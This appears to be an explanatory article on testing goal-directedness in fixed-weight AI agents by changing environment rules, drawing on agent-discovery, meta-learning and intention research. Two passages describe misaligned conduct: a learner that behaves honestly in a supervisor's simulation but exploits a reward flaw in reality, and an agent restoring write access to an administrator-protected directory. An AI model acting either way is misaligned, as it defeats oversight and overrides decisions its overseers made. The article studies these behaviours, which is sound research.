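# Adaptation to changed environment rules as a test of goal-directedness in AI systems with fixed weights

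## What the test is and the terms it uses

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its behaviour because of the outcome that behaviour produces. One behavioural test changes the rules of the system's environment so that its usual strategy no longer produces the outcome but another strategy still does. A system that pursues the outcome should find the other strategy, while one that only follows a routine should keep following it.

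The test raises special questions for artificial intelligence (AI) systems with fixed weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that a neural network acquires in training, and they are fixed if they stay the same throughout the test. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, normally have fixed weights when in use. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Agents* that AI safety researchers want tools for detecting goals because a system that competently pursues a goal can become harmful in situations its designers did not anticipate.

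### One run, two responses

Suppose an agent runs on a language model and works at a command line. A user tells it to write a report and save it as a file, without saying where. In run after run, the agent saves the file in the directory /workspace. The experimenter then makes /workspace read-only without telling the agent. On the next run, the agent issues its usual command and gets an error message.

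The agent may now repeat the same command, perhaps several times, and stop without saving the file. Or it may look into the error and either save the file in a different directory or restore write access to /workspace. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a read-only /workspace to explain the design of its tests for command-line agents.

They also describe pairs of real runs that differ in the same way. In one pair, the task includes starting a server, but a script blocks nohup, the usual launch utility. One run keeps retrying commands that rely on nohup and never gets the server working. The other reads the log of the failed launch, traces the error to nohup and launches the server directly in the background. Both runs come from the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a model, so testers compare success rates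 over many runs.

### The vocabulary

The standard terms for describing such a run come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The environment is everything the agent acts on, here the computer with its files, programs and permissions. A state is the complete condition of the environment at one moment, including which files exist and which directories accept new ones. An action is one move by the agent, here a command. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

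The environment dynamics are the rules that determine what happens after each action in each situation. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) writes them as P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Before the change, the write command leads to a state in which the file exists, but afterwards it leads to a state with an error message and no file. The dependence of an outcome on an action is called a contingency, and here the experimenter has broken the contingency between the usual command and the saved file.

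The reward is a number that scores what happens in an episode, using a rule the experimenter chooses. A grading script might give 1 if the report exists at the end of the episode and 0 if it does not. The reward can differ from the system's goal, which, if it has one, is the outcome that guides its behaviour. An agent at a command line may never see the reward.

A policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. In the simplest textbook case, the action depends only on the current state. The agent in the example needs a policy that takes the history into account, because it does not see the whole state and its screen may not show that the directory is read-only until it tries to write there. The network's context is the input it receives when it acts. For a command-line agent, this is usually the instruction, the commands so far and the terminal's output.

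A system with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes networks whose weights are frozen after training but whose activations, the network's momentary internal signals, keep changing with the input. In the file-saving run, the policy, a function from histories to actions, stays the same when the experimenter changes the directory. But the history now contains an error message, so the next action can differ. Any adaptation in such a test has to come from what is in the system's context or memory.

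Three further terms name kinds of learning that bear on this.

In-context learning is a change in a fixed model's outputs caused by examples, instructions or feedback in its input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the term for how a language model picks up a task from an instruction or a few worked examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, extended it to any learned ability to use earlier parts of a sequence for later predictions or decisions, which includes playing a role or continuing a series of numbers. Under this broader definition, an agent that responds usefully to an error message is learning in context whatever its goals are, so calling its behavior in-context learning doesn't show whether it is goal-directed.

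Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a network on many tasks so that it learns a new task from its own experience of it. The outer loop adjusts the weights across the training tasks, and the inner loop is the learning within one task. In Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' set-up, the network receives its last action and the resulting reward as part of its next input, so it has something to learn from once its weights are fixed.

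In-context reinforcement learning means improving at a task by using attempts and feedback held in context, without updating the model's weights. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as π_θ(a | s, C), where θ is the fixed weights and C is the context. They expect performance to rise as C accumulates information about the task. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, add that the context must contain evidence the model can use to improve its later decisions, so merely responding to a prompt does not qualify. They include language models that act, receive feedback and act again, but not ordinary chatbots that only recall a conversation.

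### What the experimenter changes

An experimenter can alter four things about a task, and a correct response means something different in each case.

| What changes | In the file-saving task | What a correct response shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The usual write command returns an error and saves nothing | The agent finds a new route to the old outcome |
| Reward or goal | The user now wants the report deleted | The agent follows the new instruction or reward |
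| Observation | The terminal lists files in an unfamiliar format, but every command works as before | The agent reads the new format correctly |
| Permission | The instruction forbids writing to /workspace, but the command would still work | The agent keeps to a rule |

Researchers classify these changes differently. Singh and colleagues sort them into perception, control, constraints and dynamics, and they put writable locations under constraints. Under the definition above, however, making the directory read-only changes the dynamics, because the same command now has a different consequence. For this test, the important distinction is between actions the environment blocks and actions somebody forbids. Repeating a command that no longer works cannot save the file. But if the command still works and the user has forbidden it, using it would still save the file, so an agent that stops using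 it shows regard for the rule rather than pursuit of the file.

The test changes the dynamics and holds the goal fixed so that success means the same thing before and after the change. Singh and colleagues describe a task by its instruction, its environment and its grader, and they change only the environment. If the experimenter also changed the goal, a new strategy might only reflect the new instruction. If the agent continued with its old strategy, it might have kept the old goal or failed to find a route to the new one. With the goal fixed, the old and new strategies have the outcome in common, so it is a candidate explanation for both.

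Whether something counts as a change in the dynamics or in the goal can depend on how the experimenter describes the goal. Suppose a machine has two levers and the payout moves from the left lever to the right. In the formal notation, the reward function has changed. But if the goal is to collect payouts, the goal is the same and only which lever produces them has changed. The experimenter has to state the goal before the test for the phrase "with the goal held fixed" to mean anything.

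The change must also make the old strategy fail while leaving another that works. Otherwise, the agent either has no need to adapt or cannot succeed however well it adapts. Singh and colleagues therefore keep a changed task only when the original reference solution fails in it and an adapted one succeeds.

### Hidden and announced changes

The experimenter can announce the change fully, partly or not at all. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for simulating changing environments, illustrates these options with Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice. The ice becomes more slippery, so the chance of moving in the intended direction falls. The experimenter can tell the agent nothing, tell it that the ice has changed but not by how much, or give it the new probability.

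A hidden change makes two demands, since the agent must discover that its assumption has failed and then find a strategy that works. An announced change leaves only the latter. Singh and colleagues use the name "disclosed variant" for a changed task whose instructions state the change; in the example, the instruction would mention that /workspace is read-only without suggesting what to do about it. They then compute two differences from three success rates:

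- adaptation gap = success rate in the original environment − success rate after the unannounced change
- disclosure gain = success rate in the disclosed variant − success rate after the unannounced change

When the adaptation gap is large, a large disclosure gain suggests that the agent has trouble discovering or diagnosing the change, while a small gain suggests that it has trouble acting on it. The gap should also be read alongside the original success rate, because an agent that succeeds on only 10 per cent of the original tasks cannot lose more than 10 percentage points, however rigid it is. Run and Ding caution against treating the two conditions as interchangeable, because success after a clear announcement may show little more than that the model reads its instructions.

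### Changes between episodes and during one

The timing of the change matters because it determines where the old strategy comes from. In the tests of Singh and colleagues, the altered environment is in place before the run starts, and the agent has no memory of runs in the original one. Its habit of writing to /workspace comes from training, which left it with expectations about how computers usually behave. When the change happens in the middle of an episode, the old strategy can come from the episode itself, and the context still contains a record of it working.

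Two recent designs work in this second way. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a series of cases, each with several measured features, and asks it to choose among four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule links the features to the best action. Partway through, the rule changes without announcement, so that one feature that used to matter is replaced by another and the effect of a third is reversed. The model can notice the change only from falling scores or from trial cases it chooses to run. The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) has a hidden "weather" variable that changes during play and affects how reliably actions work.

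Run and Ding regard the mixture of old and new evidence in one context as the central case, because the agent must work out which part of its record still describes the world. They argue that if the experimenter clears the history when the rules change, the test measures how fast the agent can orient itself from scratch. If changes happen only between episodes and each comes with a clear description of the task, the test mainly measures generalisation to new tasks. The read-only directory fits neither description, because no one tells the agent about the change, and clearing the history would not remove its habit, which is stored in the weights.

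### The inference and three doubts about it

The reasoning that takes an experimenter from a successful adaptation to a claim about goals has four premises.

1. In the original environment, the system regularly reaches a certain outcome by a certain strategy.
2. After the change that strategy no longer reaches the outcome, but another one does.
3. The weights, the instruction and the measure of success are the same as before.
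4. The system gives up the old strategy and finds one that reaches the same outcome.

The conclusion is that the outcome helps explain the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, and they treat this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. The premises make the conclusion a good explanation but do not guarantee it, and its strength depends on how well rival explanations account for the behaviour. Inferring that a system lacks the goal because it failed to adapt also requires assuming that it could have found the other strategy if it had been pursuing the outcome.

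The most direct rival explanation is pattern completion, which means producing the continuation that training data make likely, whether or not it serves an outcome. In many technical forum exchanges, somebody gets a permissions error and saves the file elsewhere. A language model continuing this kind of text could issue the right command even if getting the file saved played no part in why it did so. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to cover both learning a new task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training, and left open which of these occurs. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about feedback. A frozen model may do better after its context fills with earlier attempts and their scores, yet be imitating the attempts rather than learning from the scores.

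Doubts about ability arise mainly when the agent fails. An agent that repeats the failing command may have no goal that the file serves. It may also have the goal but not understand the error, or understand the error but not know another way to reach the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a common method of judging an agent's actions against a candidate goal, often by comparing them with the best possible policy for that goal. An agent can fall short on that measure because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the skill. Disclosing the change means the agent doesn't have to discover it, but the agent still needs the skill to respond.

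A successful adaptation still doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. An agent that saves the report in another directory may be trying to produce the report, pass the grader, satisfy the user or just finish a command without an error, and that one run achieves all four. Singh and colleagues also accept restoring write access to /workspace as an adaptation, since it completes the original task. But if an administrator had made the directory read-only to protect its contents, an agent that restored access and saved the report would still pass the test. An agent that stopped and reported the obstacle would fail, even if its goals included both saving the report and respecting the administrator's decision.

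## Why adapting to changed consequences counts as evidence of a goal

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. This definition rests on the idea that an agent chooses an action because it expects a certain outcome. One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. The goal of maximising profit helps explain both the old price and the new one.

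### Rocks, thermostats and other definitions

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would get past. Someone who saw only the blocked pipe might think the rock was there to stop the water.

A thermostat is a harder case because it responds to its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room got cold, making the room colder. It responds to the temperature but not to how its switching affects the temperature, so it is not an agent under their definition. If its designers had known about the change to the heater, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the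 process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) builds on this definition and treats agency as a matter of degree. To have what the paper calls functional agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes, to maintain or improve its performance. The paper describes the thermostat as having no capacity for adaptation and language models as having "contextual" adaptation, based on the conversation so far.

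Other definitions of agency start from what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as the pursuit of an objective. But such descriptions are easy to produce. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". Anyone who takes the intentional stance therefore needs a further principle to separate useful descriptions from empty ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their definition may be an elaboration of the stance, and they add an experiment. If the rock's size served to stop the water, a wider pipe should have gone with a bigger rock.

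Kenton and colleagues are more critical of a definition that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. Under that definition, a system pursues an objective if its behaviour can be described much more briefly once the objective is given. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description is already about as short as it can be, so there is nothing to compress. They also object that the measure may classify the pipe-blocking rock as an agent, because it considers only actual behaviour.

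### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse's utility, which measures how much it values the result, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

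The mouse can get the cheese in two ways after choosing right. It may move right and find the cheese there, or slip left and find the cheese there:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the ice changes so that p = 0.25, the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose. The two values then swap, so a mouse that knows about the ice should go left to arrive on the right. In general, the advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice flips whenever p or q alone crosses one half.

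| p | q | Cheese if the mouse goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

The last row is a control. The ice is more slippery, but going right is still best, so a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to switch. If it switched anyway, it would be reacting to the change itself rather than to how the change affected its chances of getting the cheese.

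Kenton and colleagues turn the example into a general method by using two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, which here means the mouse's decision D, its position X and its utility U. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule behind it. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of U is where the cheese is placed. Pushing the mouse to the left once intervenes on X, while changing the ice for every round intervenes on the mechanism of X.

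The experimenter then varies one mechanism and checks whether a second responds, holding all the others fixed. The mouse's decision rule changes when the ice changes, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. The mouse also changes direction when the cheese moves, so another arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. These arrows run from the rules governing the decision's effects back to the decision rule, whereas the arrows in an ordinary causal diagram run from the decision to its effects. There is no such arrow from the width of the pipe to the size of the rock.

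### Separating a final goal from a means

The mouse's behaviour depends on both the ice and the cheese, but this doesn't show whether it wants to be in a certain square or wants what it finds there. Kenton and colleagues settle the question by cutting causal links.

Suppose the experimenter now hands out cheese at random, so the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets any. If the mouse cared about position only as a means to cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adapting, because the ice still affects whether it gets there.

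The cheese has no link to anything further in the model, so this check cuts nothing, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is placed. A second check cuts the decision off from its effects, for example by having the ice carry the mouse in a random direction whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to respond to where the cheese is placed. Kenton and colleagues call a link between mechanisms "terminal" if it passes both checks, and they take the variable at its source, here the cheese, to be what the agent values for its own sake.

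This result depends on which variables the model contains. If the experimenter leaves out a utility but includes the things that directly affect it, the method will label those things as utilities. If the mouse wanted cheese only to feed its young, and the young were not in the model, the method would still label cheese as the final goal.

### What the method assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true decisions and utilities under five assumptions. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) states that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

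The most important assumption for behavioural tests is that the agent can learn of the change. A mouse that steps onto newly treated ice for the first time cannot know to go the other way, so its failure to switch would not be evidence about whether it wants cheese. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could become aware of the change through repeated trials with the new ice. Likewise, an experimenter who doesn't tell a language model about a change must give it some way to find out, such as an error message or a falling score.

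They also assume that agents respond optimally to every intervention, which no language model does. A third assumption is that an agent always makes the same choice between two equally good decision rules. Otherwise, a random switch could be mistaken for adaptation. Language models often choose their outputs partly at random, which is another reason to compare many runs.

The remaining assumptions concern the structure of the model. Each agent's decisions must affect its own utility, and no two agents may share a utility. In one example, a human and a robot share a utility, and the procedure wrongly merges them into a single agent. Only decision rules may respond to other mechanisms in the terminal way. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, which is easy in a grid world and much harder on a real computer.

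Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a decision, though it may then also report decisions where there are none. The model must include the goal or an intermediate step toward it. The goal must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make a change that alters the best policy, and must make it in a way the agent can respond to. A test of a language model can come closer to meeting these conditions than the stronger ones.

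### Whether a frozen policy can adapt

Kenton and colleagues write that, by their definition, a policy learned through reinforcement learning will in general not be an agent, because it is frozen after training and will not adapt to a change in how its actions affect the world. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so they consider the training process to be the agent, as they did with the thermostat and its design. They add that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Taken at face value, their argument would mean that no language model with fixed weights could pass the test.

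Whether fixed weights mean a fixed policy depends on what counts as the policy. The map from histories to actions stays constant while the history grows, as in the file-saving run. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this history the "transcript" and describes a frozen model's learning as the way its actions depend on the transcript.

On the strict reading, the policy that has to change is the whole map from transcripts to actions, which nothing during the test can change. If the model responds well to a broken command, training had already put that response in the map.

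On the other reading, the policy that has to change is the rule the model follows at a particular point in the episode, given the transcript so far. Suppose a frozen network plays the mouse's game hundreds of times in one context. Under its fixed map from transcripts to moves, it goes left twenty times and right twenty times, then goes whichever way produced more cheese. It will almost always settle on going right on the original ice and left on the reversed ice. Suppose a second network always goes right, whatever its transcript contains. Both have fixed weights, so the strict reading treats them alike, although only the first ends up reaching the cheese under both sets of rules.

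The first network can adapt to rules that differ from one episode to the next, but not to rules that change late in an episode. If the ice reverses after the network has finished its forty trials, the network will keep going the wrong way.

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* supports the second reading. In it, Kenton and colleagues consider a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on which option it chose in the first and what reward it received. When they merge the rounds into one diagram, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the reward to the mechanism of the choice, and the procedure correctly labels the choice as a decision. Yet the algorithm's code can stay the same throughout, as a frozen network's weights do. If the algorithm's changing choices count as adaptation, it is hard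 to see why a frozen network's should not.

A co-author pointed to this appendix in the online discussion of the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted, and distinguished "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, from systems that only inherit agency from evolution, design or training. A spinal reflex would only inherit its agency, while a human would be a proper agent because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The co-author described these thoughts as half-developed. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by an overlapping group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. They rank language models high, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt.

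To adapt in the relevant sense, a network has to receive evidence about the changed dynamics and use it. This requirement answers an objection that a defender of the strict reading may raise, that the other reading lets in too much because even a thermostat acts differently when its input differs. Imagine a frozen network that can see the cheese and always heads for it. If the cheese moves from right to left, the network turns left without having learned anything. On the reversed ice, it still heads for the cheese and usually slides away from it, round after round. Like the thermostat, it responds to the state of the world but not to the effects of its own actions. Run and Ding make a similar point about in-context reinforcement learning, that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) may receive a record of its past behaviour and still fail to learn in context because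 it does not use the record.

However, the strict reading strengthens the doubt about pattern completion, because a stock reply to a familiar error would also have been in the map when training ended. Pattern completion becomes a less plausible explanation if the system adapts to many different changes, including ones that training is unlikely to have covered.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour an observer counts, so they would say that neither reading is simply correct. A policy that gives different actions for different states is adaptive if any change in output counts, but it is fixed if the observer looks at it as a function, because the same input always produces the same action. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection that this makes agency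 a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

Once the experimenter has fixed the weights, limited the test to one episode and named the outcome in advance, whether the model finds a new route to that outcome is a matter of fact. Testing for adaptation within an episode is useful here because a model with fixed weights can pass or fail. But a pass supports only a claim about what guides the model's behaviour during the episode. It does not show where that guidance came from, and it may well have come from training.

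### Supplying the outcome in advance

One way to test whether a system acts for the sake of an outcome is to block its usual route to that outcome. Another is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system still acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on the second test. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car is a side effect, because he would start the fire even if something else were going to destroy the car.

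In the file-saving task from the previous section, the experimenter could put a finished report on the disk before the run. An agent that writes the report only so that it will exist can skip writing it, while one that follows a routine will write it anyway.

Ward and colleagues give two formal versions of the definition. The subjective version depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility. The behavioural version needs neither and treats the agent as a function Γ that gives a policy for each version of the world. Let M be the original world, and let M′ be the same world with certain outcomes fixed at the values the agent's original policy would have produced. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′) and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. The second condition excludes side effects.

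They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions:

1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises its expected utility under every intervention.
2. It chooses its original policy over the alternative only if the original brings strictly more utility.

The proof in one direction is short. Fixing the outcomes at the values the original policy would have produced does not change how well that policy does. If the agent switches to another policy when they are fixed, the alternative must now be at least as good, because an optimal agent would not switch to a worse policy. So the original policy was worth choosing over the alternative only because of those outcomes, which is what subjective intention requires. The second condition deals with ties. Without it, an agent might keep writing a report that already exists because doing so is no worse than stopping, and the behavioural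 version would fail to identify its intention.

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. In one exchange, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the experimenters added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a caution about allergy. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help, because it changed its advice once help was certain.

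In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice and stopped hinting. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept steering towards the banana. Mentioning the apple serves as a sham change, a control that is as noticeable as the real change but doesn't alter the best strategy. GPT-4 reacted to whether the user had said the right word, not just to the mention of a fruit.

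Another version tested whether GPT-4 would pursue a means to the goal. The experimenters told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user had, it moved on to "banana".

These exchanges demonstrate the definition on an old model, and each uses only a handful of outputs. Ward and colleagues counted a response as a changed policy if its meaning differed. They argued that GPT-4 was roughly a robustly optimal agent because it adapted to a wide range of tasks in context. But their theorem covers agents that are exactly optimal, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet this requirement.

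The goal in the banana exchange also came from the experimenters. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. If the prompt supplies the objective, the model could behave the same way without having an objective of its own. This is a fair limit on what the exchange shows, but it concerns the origin of the goal. For Miehling and colleagues, functional agency requires autonomy in choosing the means to a goal, but not in choosing the goal. Goal-directedness, as used here, likewise requires only that the outcome guides the behaviour, whoever specified it.

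Ward and colleagues raise the hardest case against their own definition. A user asks GPT-4 to translate into English a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 does so. When the experimenters add a sentence in which the user claims to already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user claimed to have that knowledge.

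Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations, both consistent with the same outputs. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. In that case, the intervention changed its beliefs, and it never intended to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have understood the text all along, and naming the explosive shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In that case, the intervention changed its goals, and it may have intended to teach the user.

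When a test changes the situation by rewording the prompt, a sentence meant only to guarantee an outcome can also draw the model's attention to a danger or hint at what the user wants. Changing the environment but not the instruction avoids part of this problem. The problem remains in the disclosed variant, where the instruction states the change.

### Reward-trained learners that fail to adapt

A system can also fail the test even when reward has shaped everything it does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied cases where the action taken differs from the one the learner's policy selected, for example because a supervisor overrides the learner or a damaged motor malfunctions. Their systems were still learning, so frozen weights did not cause the failures they found.

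In one of their tasks, adapted from earlier work, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and finds a bottle of whisky on its path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment often replaces the agent's chosen moves with random ones that tend to lead away from the goal. A learner that maximised its total reward would avoid the bottle. After 100 million training steps, two of the four learning algorithms had settled on drinking the whisky: Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, their name for a variant of another standard method. The other two avoided it. One of these was evolution strategies, which keeps the policies that collect the most reward overall.

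The difference comes from how the algorithms calculate value. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action available next. This calculation treats that next action as certain to be carried out, though after the whisky it may not be. Langlois and Everitt prove that, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning arrives at the values that would be correct if nothing ever modified the learner's actions.

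For example, suppose a Q-learning mouse on the reversed ice records the direction it actually moved instead of the direction it chose. It finds cheese on 90 per cent of its moves to the right and 10 per cent of its moves to the left, so it keeps choosing right. But choosing right usually carries it left, so it gets cheese only 30 per cent of the time. If it recorded its choices, it would find that choosing left gets it cheese 70 per cent of the time, and it would switch.

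Langlois and Everitt similarly note that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid the whisky if they observed the action they selected instead of the action as modified by the environment. The same learner, with the same reward and in the same physical situation, can therefore pass or fail the test depending on what it records.

In a further task, the learner that adapted most successfully behaved worst from a supervisor's point of view. The agent could do a job honestly for a reward of 2 or exploit a flaw for a reward of 3. Before the agent acted, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation and, if the policy exploited the flaw there, forced the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to exploit the flaw both in the simulation and in reality, so the supervisor caught them. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly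 in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the learners that got caught arguably preferable, because their behaviour reveals the flaw in the reward.

A language-model agent could face the mouse's difficulty if software between it and the computer silently replaced one of its commands and the transcript showed only the replacement. The agent would have no record of what its original command had led to, so if it kept issuing that command, this would be only weak evidence that it was not pursuing the outcome.

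## How a network with fixed weights can change its behaviour

In meta-RL, a network gets more reward during training when it makes good use of the record of its own actions and their results, which teaches it to learn from that record. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes a version closely related to that of Wang and colleagues.

### Training over whole lifetimes

The procedure of Duan and colleagues has five steps:

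1. The experimenter draws a task at random from a large family. The tasks may differ in their rewards, their dynamics or both.
2. The network starts with an empty memory and acts. At each step it receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal that marks the end of an episode.
3. When an episode ends, the task restarts but the network keeps its memory. A set number of episodes in the same task make up one lifetime.
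4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the lifetime.
5. The experimenter clears the memory, draws another task and repeats the process. After many lifetimes, the experimenter freezes the weights.

The network in these experiments is recurrent, which means that its activations carry over from each step to the next and serve as its memory. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

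J(θ) = E_{M∼ρ} E_{π_θ, M} [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^H r_H ]

Here M is a task drawn from the family ρ, r_t is the reward at step t, and H is the last step of the lifetime. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The first E averages over tasks, and the second averages over the possible outcomes of the network's actions within a task. Each action comes from π_θ(a_t | h_t), where h_t is everything the network has received since the lifetime began.

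Because the sum of rewards covers the whole lifetime, an action that brings little reward now can be worthwhile if it yields useful information. Wang and colleagues tested this with eleven options. Nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact reward revealed which option gave 5. The trained network chose the informative option first and then received 5 on each remaining step. A learner that maximised only its next reward would never have chosen the informative option.

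The same training can prepare a network for unfamiliar dynamics. Duan and colleagues generated small environments with ten states and five actions, and drew new rewards and transition probabilities for every lifetime. Over 10 episodes, the frozen network collected an average reward of 156, compared with 150 for the best algorithm designed by people and 100 for random choice. Over 100 episodes, it collected 1,914, slightly less than the 1,974 for the best designed algorithm. Duan and colleagues think that longer lifetimes make the outer loop's problem harder.

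### When to give up on an option

A fixed rule can produce a change of strategy. For example, suppose two options, left and right, pay out with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and there is a 0.05 chance after each step that these probabilities swap. If left was certainly the better option one step ago, the belief in left, which is the probability that it is still better, is 0.95. The agent chooses left and gets nothing.

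A loss has probability 0.2 if left is still the better option and 0.8 if it is not. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the earlier belief, and a second calculation allows for a swap before the next choice:

- after the loss: (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.826
- allowing for a swap: 0.826 × 0.95 + 0.174 × 0.05 = 0.793

A second loss on the left lowers the agent's belief that left is better from 0.793 to about 0.49. Right is now slightly more likely to be the better option, so the agent should switch. It has no reason to keep testing left, because in this game both choices are equally informative about which option is better.

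The agent follows the same rule throughout, which is to update its belief and choose the likelier option. This rule sometimes makes it switch after only one loss. Suppose the agent has just switched to right, wins once and then loses once. Its belief in right goes from 0.51 to 0.78 and then to 0.47, so it returns to left. A network that had only learned to switch after two losses in a row would stay on right.

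How quickly the rule switches options depends on the chance of a swap. With a chance of 0.05, the belief can never rise above 0.95 at the moment of choice, so two losses in a row are always enough to cause a switch. If the options never swapped, each win on the left would multiply the odds in its favour by four and each loss would divide them by four. A learner that started from even odds and won ten times would then need eleven losses before it switched. If an experimenter swapped the options on a network trained only in that stable version, its long run of losing choices would look like a routine, even though the network could be choosing for the sake of payouts throughout and underestimating how often the options swap.

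Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which two options gave a reward with probability p and 1 − p. The value of p jumped often in some lifetimes and rarely in others, and rewards were the network's only evidence of which kind of lifetime it was in. Its choices fitted a higher learning rate in the fast-changing lifetimes, meaning each new outcome shifted its estimates further. It also lost less reward than a simple learner with the best single learning rate.

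### Why training produces Bayesian rules

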